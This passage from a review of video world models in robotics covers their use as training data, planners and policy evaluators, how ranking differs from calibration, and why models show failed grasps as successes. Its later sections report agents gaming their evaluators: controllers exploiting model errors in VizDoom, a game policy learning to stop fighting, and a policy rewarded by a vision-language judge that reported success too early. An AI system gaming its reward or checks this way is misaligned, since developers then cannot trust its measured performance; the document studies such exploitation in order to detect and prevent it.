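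For the third role, *policy evaluator*, the researchers ran five versions of π0.5 of differing skill inside two models and compared the success rates with those in the simulator. The success rates in Ctrl-World, a model that takes the robot's actions as input, correlated strongly with the simulator's. The correlation was weaker for Cosmos-Predict 2.5. Both models made the policies look more successful than they were.

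#### Do the video scores predict any of this?

Shang and colleagues averaged 16 video scores into one number, EWMScore. Its correlation was 0.825 with human ratings, 0.600 with a model's success as a data source and 0.360 with its success as a planner. They conclude that good-looking video isn't reliably useful.

These correlations are weak evidence for that claim, though it may be true. If the last correlation was calculated from the six models in the table, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.91. The data are compatible with no relationship, or with one as strong as the relationship with human ratings.

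Individual scores can also do better than the average. The image-quality score, which measures sharpness and noise, ranks the six models as data sources in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.83. For the models as planners, the correlation is 0.14. With 16 scores and only six models, one close match is likely to occur by chance, so this result is not a sound basis for picking a model. But the results don't rule out that better images make better training examples.

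One of the 16 scores, *action following*, can be a misleading measure of control. The tester gives the model the same first frame with three different instructions and scores how much the three videos differ. The score doesn't depend on whether any video follows its instruction, so a model that produces random movements could score well. Ctrl-World had the most accurate arm movements of all 14 models but the fourth-lowest action-following score. The text-driven version of Cosmos-Predict 2.5 had the highest action-following score and the second-least accurate movements.

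### Can a robot carry out what the video shows?

In *RoboWM-Bench* (2026), the generator also has to produce the plan. It receives a picture of a scene and a description of a task, and generates a video of a human hand or a robot arm performing the task. Software then extracts the movements, and a simulated robot repeats them in a reconstruction of the scene.

For a hand, the software estimates each finger's position in three dimensions. The midpoint between the thumb and index finger becomes the gripper's position, and the smallest gap between the thumb and any other finger determines how far the gripper opens. For a robot arm, an inverse dynamics model estimates the joint movements from pairs of frames. The benchmark checks intermediate steps, such as grasping and lifting, as well as the final result, so a developer can see where an attempt failed.

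The models included Veo 3.1, two versions of Wan and Cosmos-Predict2.5. Movements taken from videos of hands succeeded more often than those from videos of robots. The researchers suggest that web video contains many more hands than robots, and they found that generated robot arms were more likely to change shape during a movement. Success fell on longer tasks, and folding a towel was especially hard. Further training on 50 real recordings per task substantially improved Cosmos-Predict2.5 on the robot videos.

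Unlike in World-in-World, the generator in this test never receives an action, so it doesn't have to predict the result of a bad plan. A generator that always shows success could do well here as long as the movements it shows are feasible, but it would be useless for choosing between plans. An attempt may also fail because of errors in the extracted movements or the reconstructed scene. The researchers checked both, partly by replaying real movements in the reconstructions and comparing the outcomes.

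### Practising inside a video model

*WorldArena 2.0*, a May 2026 follow-up by Shang, Tang and colleagues, tests whether a policy can improve by training inside a video model. The researchers first trained π0.5 on 1,000 expert examples. They then trained it further inside one of seven video models, using a separate network to determine when it received a reward, and tested it in the simulator.

| Where the policy practised | Click bell | Adjust bottle |
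|---|---|---|
| No practice | 43.8% | 55.1% |
| iVideoGPT | 52.5% | 56.3% |
| IRASim | 53.1% | 61.3% |
| OpenSora | 56.3% | 60.2% |
| Cosmos-Predict 2.5 | 67.4% | 63.5% |
| RoboScape | 68.8% | 60.7% |
| Ctrl-World | 69.5% | 70.7% |
| WoVR | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| The simulator itself | 87.3% | 78.9% |

Practice in any of the models improved the policy at least a little. For each task, practice in the best model brought roughly 70% of the improvement that practice in the simulator did. This is a much better result for manipulation than World-in-World's. The test is also demanding, because the policy repeatedly acts on generated frames and would learn bad behavior from a model with serious faults.

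Shang and colleagues attribute the small gains from OpenSora, IRASim and iVideoGPT to poor video quality. That is plausible, although IRASim had the second-most accurate arm movements of the 14 models in the original WorldArena. The reward network also matters, since success at clicking the bell after an agent practiced in Cosmos-Predict 2.5 fell from 67.4% to 54.1% when a general vision-language model gave the rewards instead.

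#### Touch and real robots

The same researchers extended three video models to predict touch-sensor signals. The model with the best PSNR for touch (21.3 decibels) inserted an HDMI plug on every attempt, the second-best (14.0) did so 70% of the time, and the worst (13.4) never did. SSIM would have ranked the last two in the wrong order. All three failed every attempt to lift a bottle, while a policy with no world model succeeded 80% of the time. Shang and colleagues think that this longer task needs sustained control of force, which the models can't yet plan.

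Six models served as planners for a real two-armed robot that had to pour water and wipe a table. The highest success rate on either task was 50%, and the model that reached it scored zero on the other task. The rank correlation between success in the original simulator and on the real robot was 0.35, compared with 0.77 between two simulators. Both correlations are imprecise because they are based on only six models.

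With 12 models, the researchers could also test whether video scores carry over between the three platforms. Rankings by physical realism, which includes the accuracy of the arm's path, were fairly stable, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84 between platforms. Correlations for controllability rankings were only −0.03 to 0.42, which is unsurprising because one of the three controllability scores is the action-following score described above.

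### Better video, better control

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent case for better video in *Video Prediction Policy 2*. They argue that robot policies built on video generators often fail because the generator predicts the wrong movement, so they set out to improve the predictions first.

Researchers continued training Wan2.1 on a large collection of videos of people and robots handling objects. Each clip covers one complete event, such as picking up a cup, and has a caption that specifies the object, the hand or gripper, and how it moves. A vague caption would fit many different videos, so the model might learn to rely on accidental patterns in the recordings.

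An automatic grader then judged whether generated videos followed their instructions, using 50 new scenes for human hands and 50 for robots.

| Generator | Human hands | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1 (the starting point) | 32% | 4% |
| Cosmos3, 64 billion parameters | 70% | 78% |
| New model, trained on clips of fixed length | 48% | 42% |
| New model, trained on complete events | 80% | 90% |

To turn this generator into a policy, the researchers trained it to predict eight seconds in a single pass and added a smaller network that takes its internal state as input and produces two seconds of movement. On ten kinds of real-robot task that it had not been trained on, the policy succeeded 58.5% of the time, compared with 40.0% for π0.5 and 20.5% for Fast-WAM, another policy built on a Wan generator. In RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 tasks, the policy succeeded 32.3% of the time, compared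 with 22.5% for OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra and 13.9% for the best specialised robot policy in the comparison.

The policies that predicted video better also controlled the robot better, but the experiments don't show that better prediction was the cause, because the policies also differed in design and in how the researchers prepared the training data. The comparison of complete events with fixed-length clips evaluated only the videos, not the robot's performance. A direct test would attach the same action network to generators of different quality and run each on the robot.

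How "better" is measured also matters. The grader assessed instruction following by checking whether the right thing happened to the right object. FVD and aesthetic scores don't measure this, so a strong link between instruction following and control wouldn't show that those scores predict control.

### Does the agent need pixels at all?

The action network in Guo and colleagues' policy uses the generator's compressed codes, which take about 0.12 seconds to produce, instead of finished frames. Other models, such as Meta's V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel (the LeWM of the previous section), don't learn to generate frames at all. They plan in a *latent space*, meaning a space of learned features.

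An encoder turns the current image into a list of features $z_0$ and the goal image into $z_{\text{goal}}$. A predictor $f$ then works out how the features change with each action, and the planner looks for the actions that minimise

$$\left\| \hat{z}_H - z_{\text{goal}} \right\|, \qquad \hat{z}_{k+1} = f(\hat{z}_k, a_k), \quad \hat{z}_0 = z_0$$

This is visual foresight that predicts features instead of pixels. The encoder can leave out details like wood grain and shadows, so the predictor doesn't use capacity on them. The agent also doesn't have to render hundreds of videos before each move.

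LeWorldModel's success on short versions of PushT shows that an agent can plan from images without predicting future ones. It succeeds much less often on longer versions, so avoiding pixel prediction doesn't solve the problem of planning far ahead. The encoder may also discard information that the task requires, such as whether a gripper is touching a handle, and a planner that measures distance in features can't use that missing information.

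The evidence from earlier sections is mixed. V-JEPA 2's features contained more information about the robot's actions than the codes of models with higher PSNR did. But models that reconstruct frames generally did best in Keller and colleagues' exploration experiments, and sharper detail seems to have helped the Atari agents that trained inside a diffusion model. Pixels may be a useful training target even if the agent never needs to see the frames the model produces.

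World-in-World suggests that generating frames is also useful because other models can interpret them. Its vision-language model could evaluate videos from generators it had never been used with because it could already interpret images. A latent planner needs its own way of scoring outcomes, and distance to a goal image doesn't help an agent that has to answer a question about a building.

However, a single image may be enough for that. In question answering, the agent received only the last frame of each simulated plan. In recognition, two older systems that generate still images scored 57.0% and 57.5%, while unadapted video generators other than Runway Gen4 scored between 55.4% and 59.5%, though the still-image systems also had exact depth measurements. To decide where to look next, the agent mostly needs to know what it will see when it arrives, so the frames in between matter less.

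## Can a video world model replace real trials when policies are tested?

A video world model can replace many of the real trials a developer would run to choose between similar policies. Real trials are still needed to measure how often a robot succeeds, because current models often get the success rate wrong even when they rank the policies correctly.

### From a first frame to a success rate

The usual procedure needs one real picture per trial:

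1. Take a camera image of a real scene, and an instruction such as "put the banana in the bowl".
2. Have the policy choose its first actions from that image.
3. Have the world model generate the frames that follow, and let the policy choose its next actions from those.
4. At the end of the episode, have a judge mark success or failure.
5. Repeat this for many scenes, and compare the share of successes with the share on the real robot.

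Unlike in a frame-substitution test, nothing real happens after the first image, so the judge's mistakes add to the model's.

In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) used GPT-4o to judge whether each run succeeded. On recordings with known outcomes, it recognised 95% of the successes in a simulator and 81% of those on a real robot, and it never marked a failed simulator run as a success. Even if the generated video were perfect, a judge that missed 19% of successes and made no other mistakes would measure real success rates of 80%, 60% and 40% as 65%, 49% and 32%, which ranks the policies correctly but understates how often each one succeeds.

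To reduce random errors, *World-Gymnast* (2026) takes the majority of five verdicts on each video. Voting can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time, and Khose, Zhang and colleagues found that different vision-language models have opposing biases that don't cancel when combined. The judge may also receive only a few frames, such as the first, middle and last of each 40-frame episode in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*.

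### Ranking and calibration

Suppose *n* policies have real success rates $R_1, \dots, R_n$ and the world model estimates them as $\hat{R}_1, \dots, \hat{R}_n$. Most studies report the *Pearson correlation*,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})(\hat{R}_i - \bar{\hat{R}})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{R}_i - \bar{\hat{R}})^2}}$$

where a bar means the average over policies. It is 1 if the points $(R_i, \hat{R}_i)$ lie exactly on a rising straight line, whichever line that is.

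The *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) measures errors in the order. For each policy, it looks at the others that the model puts on the wrong side of it and takes the largest difference in real success rate. It then averages these differences over all the policies:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j|\cdot \mathbb{1}\left[(\hat{R}_i < \hat{R}_j) \ne (R_i < R_j)\right]$$

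The last factor is 1 if the order of the two policies in the model differs from their real order, and 0 otherwise. Swapping two nearly equal policies therefore adds only a small penalty.

*Calibration* is how accurate the estimated rates are. A simple measure is the average absolute difference between $\hat{R}_i$ and $R_i$. The following example shows how much the three can differ.

| | Real rate | Model A | Model B |
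|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 80% | 95% | 78% |
| Policy 2 | 60% | 90% | 50% |
| Policy 3 | 40% | 85% | 52% |
| Pearson correlation | | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.13 |
| Average error | | 30 points | 8 points |

Model A's estimates correlate perfectly with the real success rates and rank the policies correctly, but they overstate the worst policy's success rate by 45 points. Someone who trusted them might deploy a robot that fails more often than it succeeds. Model B's estimates are much closer to the real rates, but they swap policies 2 and 3 in the ranking. Its MMRV is (0 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3, because the real success rates of those two policies differ by 0.2 and policy 1 is ranked correctly.

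Yu and colleagues argue that a model for evaluating policies needs both good ranking and good calibration. The published evidence is much stronger for ranking.

### WorldGym

In *WorldGym*, Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested policies in a video model trained on recordings from many kinds of robot. Their main comparison used 17 tasks for a real robot arm, with ten trials each. The success rates below come from a summary of the paper, Paper Notes' *WorldGym*.

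| Policy | Real robot | WorldGym |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1-X | 18.5% | 15.5% |
| Octo | 20.0% | 23.8% |
| OpenVLA | 70.6% | 67.4% |

The average error is only about 3 points, so WorldGym was well calibrated for these policies, and it also ranked them in the correct order. However, the only meaningful part of that ranking is that it put OpenVLA far ahead. RT-1-X and Octo are 1.5 points apart in real trials, and with 170 trials each, that difference has a standard error of about 4 points, so it is too small to tell which is better.

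Task by task, the correlation was 0.78. Pooling tasks and policies in one correlation can make a world model look more accurate than it is, because OpenVLA beats the other policies by 50 points. A world model that gave each policy its correct average on every task would get a positive correlation without distinguishing hard tasks from easy ones. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* reports a newer run of the same 17 tasks in five other world models, and calculates the correlation both within each policy and over all 51 task-policy combinations.

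Quevedo and colleagues also report that WorldGym correctly ranked different versions, sizes and training stages of the same policy. Such rankings may be its most practical use. According to Paper Notes, a check in WorldGym takes less than an hour on a graphics card, while real trials take days.

#### Policies that the model doesn't know

In a harder test in the 2025 version of the work, Quevedo and colleagues ran OpenVLA in the LIBERO simulator and in their world model, which had trained partly on OpenVLA's runs in LIBERO. They then added random noise to OpenVLA's actions, which produced worse policies whose behaviour was less like the world model's training data.

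| Policy | LIBERO | World model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (average of four sets of tasks) | 67% | 42% |
| With noise of 0.1 | 9% | 50% |
| With noise of 0.2 | 6% | 28% |
| With noise of 0.5 | 0% | 12% |

The world model underestimated the familiar policy on all four sets of tasks and overestimated all three noisy policies. The researchers point out that it still ranked the noisy policies correctly. But they reported the familiar and noisy policies separately, and comparing the two groups is more worrying. In the simulator, unmodified OpenVLA scored 58 points higher than the version with a little noise, but in the world model it scored 8 points lower. The estimate of 50% has a standard error of 15 points, so the reversal could be chance, but the world model clearly missed the 58-point difference.

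*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* warns that a video world model that matches real trials on familiar policies may still misrank a policy that reaches new states.

### Gemini Robotics policies in Veo

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most thorough comparisons with real robots. The Google DeepMind team trained Veo 2 further on robot recordings so that it would follow a sequence of arm positions. The resulting model generates the views from four cameras together, because the policies use all four.

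The team tested eight versions of one policy on a two-armed robot. The five tasks included putting grapes in a box and a snack bar in a lunch bag. The team varied the objects, backgrounds and wording of the instructions, sometimes with typing errors or in another language, for a total of 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each generated episode lasted eight seconds, and people judged the results. The study used more than 1,600 real trials, including those in the tests described below.

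Veo ranked the eight versions accurately, and its estimates correlated strongly with the real success rates. But the estimates were too low, as the first WorldGym estimates for OpenVLA had been. In WorldArena the estimates were too high, so developers have no standard correction that they could apply to every model.

#### Scenes that nobody has built

A generated test can begin from an edited picture. The researchers used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up. A second version of Veo then filled in the other three camera views. The researchers rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects to check the predictions.

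For the policy that did best on ordinary scenes, Veo predicted that the toys would affect performance least, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar object most. These predictions agreed with the real trials (MMRV 0.06, correlation 0.86). A correlation over so few kinds of change is imprecise, but the videos also showed why the policy failed. When told to pick up an unfamiliar pink brush, the robot went for a banana instead. A developer can act on this kind of error without knowing the exact success rate.

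Veo was also good at comparing five policies when the background changed or there were toys on the table. Comparing them on unfamiliar objects was harder, because none of the five succeeded often.

#### Looking for dangerous behaviour

Developers can use the same method to test situations that would be risky to stage. Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes with a hazard, such as a knife or a person's hand, and an instruction that the robot could carry out safely or unsafely. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to discard scenes in which the picture or the instruction alone was enough to judge safety.

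In one generated episode, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a nearby person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still lying on it. The team repeated these scenes with props and saw the same behaviour.

This is a good way to find problems, because a developer can check each one in a controlled real test. It is much weaker evidence that a policy is safe. The study does not estimate how many dangerous actions Veo fails to show, and it reports that Veo has difficulty with contact, especially with small objects. In one video, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another. Eight-second episodes would also miss anything that goes wrong later.

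### Other ranking studies

Two studies compared results from video models with those from RoboArena, a collection of real-robot trials of general-purpose policies. One of them, Runway's *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation*, had about ten people rate the robot's progress in each of 1,450 generated episodes. Across eight policies, the ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with the real results. They ranked the best and worst policies correctly but misordered some of the six in between, which performed similarly. Runway says that the study tests ranking and that calibration still needs work.

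*Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* reports a correlation of 0.989 for eight policies over 4,188 episodes. Its judge is a vision-language model with a list of criteria, intended to keep errors in the video from affecting the verdict. With only eight policies, the 95% confidence interval for Runway's correlation runs from about 0.74 to 0.99, so the difference between the two correlations may be due to chance.

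*GigaWorld-1* (2026) studies what makes a video model a good evaluator, using a benchmark called WMBench that covers seven world models, eight manipulation tasks and more than 324,000 generated episodes. It concludes that following actions consistently over long episodes matters more than short-term visual realism. The paper's own model, built on these findings, beat strong baselines by 14.9% on the benchmark's main measure of agreement with real behaviour.

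### Replaying real failures

A world model can estimate a policy's success rate correctly even when it mispredicts individual attempts. If it predicts success for ten attempts that failed and failure for ten that succeeded, the total doesn't change. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks each attempt separately. It gives a world model the first frame and recorded actions from a real robot's attempt, then compares the predicted outcome with the real one.

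The strength of this open-loop test is that the right answer is known for every attempt, including the failures.

The test set has 335 episodes from two kinds of robot and human hands, covering fruit picking, towel hanging, water pouring and drawer pulling. In 275 of them, a person controlled the robot or used their own hands. These episodes last about two minutes each, and roughly 40% of the attempts in them fail. In the other 60 episodes, a policy controlled the robot.

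The *physical state correctness* score measures outcomes. A vision-language model checks the final frame of each attempt against statements about the real result, for example that the gripper is holding the green cup. The *spatial alignment* score measures how closely the arm and the objects follow their real paths. Both scores run from 0 to 100. The table shows results for the AgiBot G2, a two-armed robot, when people controlled it.

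| Model | Outcome, first 30 s | Outcome, whole episode | Alignment, first 30 s | Alignment, whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 54.0 | 37.6 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 57.1 | 29.4 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 54.0 | 18.1 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 67.4 | 25.3 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 81.4 | 73.5 |

The whole-episode outcome scores of the first four models are very poor. To check the measure, the researchers replaced some real outcome frames with frames from the previous attempt, when the objects were in a different state. The score fell by 68% on average, so a wrong frame still received about a third of the points.

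GE-Sim 2.0 did best, and Duan and colleagues suggest this may be because it receives the arm's position as a map aligned with the image. It had also trained on an earlier AgiBot robot. On the other robot, its lead in overall score shrank from about 20 points to 7.

#### The arm is right and the object is wrong

The overall alignment score doesn't show how much better the models did on the arm than on the objects. Over the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm and 45.4 for the object, while IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. Every model scored higher on the arm or hand than on the object, for both robots and for human hands.

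The arm is easier to predict than the objects it handles, because the actions largely determine where it goes. Where a piece of fruit goes depends on whether the fingers close around it, and a few millimetres may decide that. In one recording, the gripper missed the fruit, but the generated video showed it picking the fruit up. In another, the predicted arm followed its real path well, with an alignment of 80.8, but the video showed a drawer staying open when the real robot had closed it.

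Good tracking doesn't guarantee the right outcome. On the episodes recorded with a policy in control, GE-Sim 2.0 scored much higher than IRASim on alignment (78.7 to 51.6) but no higher on outcomes (57.0 to 62.2, a difference within the margin of error).

The main scores don't separate missed grasps shown as successes from good grasps shown as failures, so we can't use them to work out how common each error is. This matters for estimating success rates, because the first error raises the estimate and the second lowers it.

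### Why do models turn failures into successes?

Most robot recordings are demonstrations, in which a skilled operator closes the gripper only when it is in the right place. In these recordings, an object nearly always rises after the gripper closes and lifts. A model can predict this almost perfectly without using any information about whether the fingers are touching anything.

Suppose that 95% of the grasps in the training data succeed, and that the model can't distinguish a good grasp from a near miss. If it learns this success rate, it will show the object rising 95% of the time, even after a miss. The model has fitted its data correctly, but it will show far too many successes when used to test a policy that often misses.

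The model also has little reason to learn the difference. If a fraction *f* of grasps fail, then knowing in advance which ones will fail reduces the average log loss by at most

$$H(f) = -f\log_2 f - (1-f)\log_2(1-f)$$

bits per grasp. This is 0 if no grasp in the data fails, 0.29 if 5% do and 0.72 if 20% do. Going from 5% to 20% failures makes the distinction two and a half times as valuable to the model. In a pixel loss, it also has to compete with everything else in the frame.

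A false success affects the rest of the episode too. After a real miss, a good policy might try again, but if the generated video shows the fruit in the gripper, the policy moves on to the bowl and the judge sees a completed task.

#### How false successes affect the estimates

Let *p* be a policy's real success rate, *h* the share of its failures that come out as successes, and *m* the share of its successes that come out as failures. The estimated rate is then

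$$\hat{p} = (1-m)\,p + h\,(1-p)$$

Model A in the earlier example fits this exactly, with *h* = 0.75 and *m* = 0. It shows three quarters of failures as successes, which turns 80%, 60% and 40% into 95%, 90% and 85%. The correlation is perfect as long as *h* and *m* are the same for every policy and add up to less than 1, even when the estimates are far from the real success rates.

The ranking becomes unreliable when *h*, the share of failures that look like successes, differs between policies. A policy that succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise misses by a wide margin might have an *h* of 0.10, for an estimated success rate of 64%. Another that succeeds 40% of the time but nearly always misses narrowly when it fails might have an *h* of 0.75, for an estimate of 85%, which would rank it above the better policy.

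The noisy versions of OpenVLA suggest that *h* varies. If the world model never turned successes into failures, it must have turned about 45% of failures into successes at the lowest noise level, but only 12% at the highest. Perhaps wild movements are easier to recognise as failures than slightly inaccurate ones.

#### What developers have tried

Training on failures, the obvious remedy, did not eliminate the errors described above. All five models in the table trained on the *WorldOracle* training set for the AgiBot G2, which has 1,779 episodes. About 20% of the attempts in it fail or go badly. The main results include no model trained without those failures, so we can't tell how much they helped. They probably did help, as Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest, since including unfamiliar actions in the training data improved predictions there.

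Failures from real policies may be more useful than staged ones, because they show the mistakes that policies tend to make. The humanoid robot company 1X reports that its world model evaluated policies more accurately as it trained on more recordings of policies acting on their own. Adding these recordings also makes the training data more similar to the behavior of the policies being tested.

One could also correct the estimates. Replaying recorded trials, as *WorldOracle* does, gives a rough idea of *h* and *m*, and solving the formula for *p* gives

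$$p = \frac{\hat{p}-h}{1-m-h}$$

With *h* = 0.75 and *m* = 0, the denominator is 0.25, so every error in $\hat{p}$ becomes four times as large. The correction also needs real recordings of the policy being tested, or of one that fails in the same way.

### What a high correlation allows

A high correlation supports using the model to choose among policies like those in the comparison, on similar tasks, if the estimated differences are large enough. How large depends on the spread of the policies as well as on the correlation. If their real success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points and the correlation is 0.95, the best straight-line prediction of a policy's real rate is typically off by

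$$20\sqrt{1-0.95^2} \approx 6.2 \text{ points}$$

If these errors are independent and normally distributed, a policy with a predicted lead of 20 points over another is actually better about 99% of the time, but one with a predicted lead of 5 points is better only 71% of the time. A developer could use the model to discard weak candidates and then run real trials on the two or three that remain.

The same correlation is weak evidence that the model can evaluate new kinds of policies. The eight policies in the Veo study were versions of a single system, so they probably failed in similar ways. A policy with a different design or training data may make mistakes that the model predicts less accurately. The risk is greatest for a policy trained inside the model, because that policy may have learned to exploit the model's errors.

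A high correlation between results in the world model and in real trials does not establish a policy's real success rate. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than 1% of the time, a developer needs about 300 real trials in a row without a failure. Generating 30,000 episodes with the model instead would reduce the random error in the estimate, but it would not reduce the share of failures that the model wrongly shows as successes.

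## When do control-based tests mislead?

A control-based test misleads when its score reflects something other than the world model, such as the planner, the choice of task or luck. The agent also affects which of the model's errors matter. Planners tend to pick plans that the model overrates, and policies can learn to avoid situations that the model predicts poorly.

### One score for several parts

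A success rate depends on the planner, the cost function and the judge as well as on the model. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, planned routes through a door between two rooms using DINO-WM, a released model that predicts image features. The standard planner solved 39% of 148 problems. Adding a term to the cost function raised this to 76% with the same world model. If two papers had reported those figures separately, the difference would have looked like progress in world models.

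Control-based tests can also mislead when the model used to judge success makes mistakes. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy whose only reward came from a vision-language model acting as the judge. The reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task because the judge often reported success too early. A perfect world model wouldn't have fixed this. Testers often need such a judge because few world models output object positions. Wang and colleagues found that only 6 of 163 papers presenting a model gave access to object states or physical parameters during a run.

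The best remedy is to keep the planner, cost function and judge the same, and then run the true simulator in place of the model to get an upper limit on performance, as VP² does. A further run without a world model shows whether prediction helped at all. But Jena and colleagues found that only 11 of 160 benchmarks explicitly compare policies that use a world model with policies that act directly.

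In *Events, Not Pixels*, Liu and Tang (2026) replaced some of the predicted frames in 60-step forecasts of Atari games with real ones. A separate network, the same for every model of a game, read the rewards from the frames. For a diffusion model of Freeway, replacing only the steps around rewards and game endings, an average of 2.8 of the 60, removed 69% of the error in the predicted return. Replacing the same number of random steps removed none. Replacing every frame removed 86% of the error, so the other 14% came from the test itself.

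### Exploiting the model's errors

*Model exploitation* occurs when a planner or policy scores well inside a model by using the model's errors, then fails in the real environment. The best-known case is in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). In one scenario of the shooting game VizDoom, monsters throw fireballs across a room, and the agent has to survive for up to 2,100 steps. The researchers recorded 10,000 episodes of random play, then trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers and another to predict how those numbers change and whether the agent dies. A small controller learned to play entirely inside these predictions.

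In early experiments, the controller found movements that kept the monsters from firing at all in some episodes, and others that made fireballs vanish as they started to form. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller also received the prediction network's memory as input, which made the network's faults easier to find.

Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to add randomness. Their network predicts a probability distribution, and a setting called the temperature controls how widely it samples from that distribution. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures:

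| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so the agent had nothing to learn. At 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, and the agent did better in the real game than in training. Finding the best temperature, however, required testing in the real game.

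Yu and colleagues measure exploitation by the *exploitability gap*, the return an optimised policy earns in the model minus its real return. Here the gap is 1,893 steps at a temperature of 0.10 and −174 at 1.15. It is closest to zero at 1.30, but the controller survived longer at 1.15, so a small gap doesn't guarantee the best policy.

#### Why more planning can make plans worse

Even a simple optimiser can exploit a model's errors. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 equally good plans, and the model's scoring errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest score will be 3.2 points too high on average. With ten plans, the average is 1.5 points.

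Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) argue in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* that when a video world model is used to compare more actions, it may turn up a better one, but overestimates also become more likely, especially for actions that are rare in the training data. Generating several videos for each action reduces random error but does not remove consistent bias.

Tian, Wen and Li measured the effect with DINO-WM. Their planner sampled 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, sampled new ones like them, and repeated this for 30 rounds. They executed the plan from every round. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. In a longer run, success fell to 28% after 60 rounds. The planner solved 122 problems in at least one round, but its final plan failed on 64 of them.

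Policies also exploit models that generate video. In *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), a robot policy trained in a video model at first settled on moving in front of a cube, because the model mispredicted the results of that path. After the researchers retrained the model on real attempts, the policy grasped more precisely. *WoVR* (2026) describes long generated episodes in which errors build up until the video shows a false success, and training then rewards the policy for it. To limit this, *WoVR* starts some episodes close to the decisive moments, so that fewer predicted steps come before them.

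#### Is exploitation inevitable?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order from reality. The paper proves that, on a large enough set of policies, essentially every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or rates them all the same. But the two policies may be almost equally good, and an optimiser may never come across them, so a developer can't use the theorem to predict how much exploitation will reduce performance. The paper also considers a looser definition that ignores small reversals, and derives a planning horizon within which larger ones can't occur.

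Stronger optimisers don't always exploit a model's errors more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners on a simulated navigation task. When planning ten steps ahead, they all overestimated the return by 2.05 to 2.19 points. The paper found no evidence that adding a gradient-based optimiser to a sampling planner increased exploitation.

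#### Detecting and preventing it

A model's own predictions may not show that a plan will fail. Tian, Wen and Li tried to tell failed plans from successful ones using the predicted cost and several measures of how unusual the predicted states looked. On two tasks, most of these signals did little better than guessing.

Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, found the same with a policy for a battle game between two teams of five heroes. The world model predicts the state of the game instead of images, and the policy trained only inside it. The policy repeatedly went from winning about 30 of 60 real games to winning between 0 and 8 within a few training updates. The reward inside the model barely tracked this decline, with a correlation of 0.23. The policy was learning to stop fighting, which the model wrongly predicted would earn reward.

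Kieto fixed this by retraining the model on the policy's latest real games, removing the penalty for dying, and keeping the policy close to the version that had won the most real games. The final policy won 70% of 600 new games from one side of the map, up from 34% at the start. It won none from the other side, but its opponent also won none from that side when it played against itself.

The penalty that helped DINO-WM is a remedy that takes fewer resources. A small network infers the actions that should have produced the predicted states, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't match. In this experiment, the main fault was wrong position labels in the training data. Fine-tuning the model on corrected labels raised success to 82%, slightly more than the penalty did.

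Kim and colleagues instead test whether a model is reliable enough to plan with. For a planner π and any fixed action *b*, they calculate

$$\text{Cert}_b = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{u}_\pi - \hat{u}_b\right] - \varepsilon\,\|\alpha_b - \alpha_\pi\|$$

The first term is the predicted gain from following the planner instead of always taking *b*. The number ε is the model's estimated error. Each α is the probability of choosing an action divided by that action's share of the recordings, so it is large for rare actions. The model passes if the result is above zero, or above a small negative tolerance, for every *b*.

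Suppose the planner always chooses an action that makes up 5% of the recordings, *b* makes up 50%, and ε is 0.05. The two weights are 20 and 2, and the norm is √(0.05 × 20² + 0.5 × 2²), or about 4.7. The planner then needs a predicted gain of more than 0.23. If its action made up 25% of the recordings, a gain of 0.12 would be enough.

In a simulated block-pushing task, decisions that passed a version of this test fell short of the best available action by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.38 for the rest. Video quality didn't separate good decisions from bad ones.

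Developers can also train the model on its likely mistakes. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) looks for small changes to states and actions that most increase the model's error, and adds them to the training data. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues altered successful robot demonstrations, for instance by releasing an object too early, and carried out the altered versions to see what happened. When a model was trained only on successful demonstrations, its predictions for failed attempts to move a cup looked more like success in 27 of 30 cases. When the training also included the altered versions, this fell to 10 of 30.

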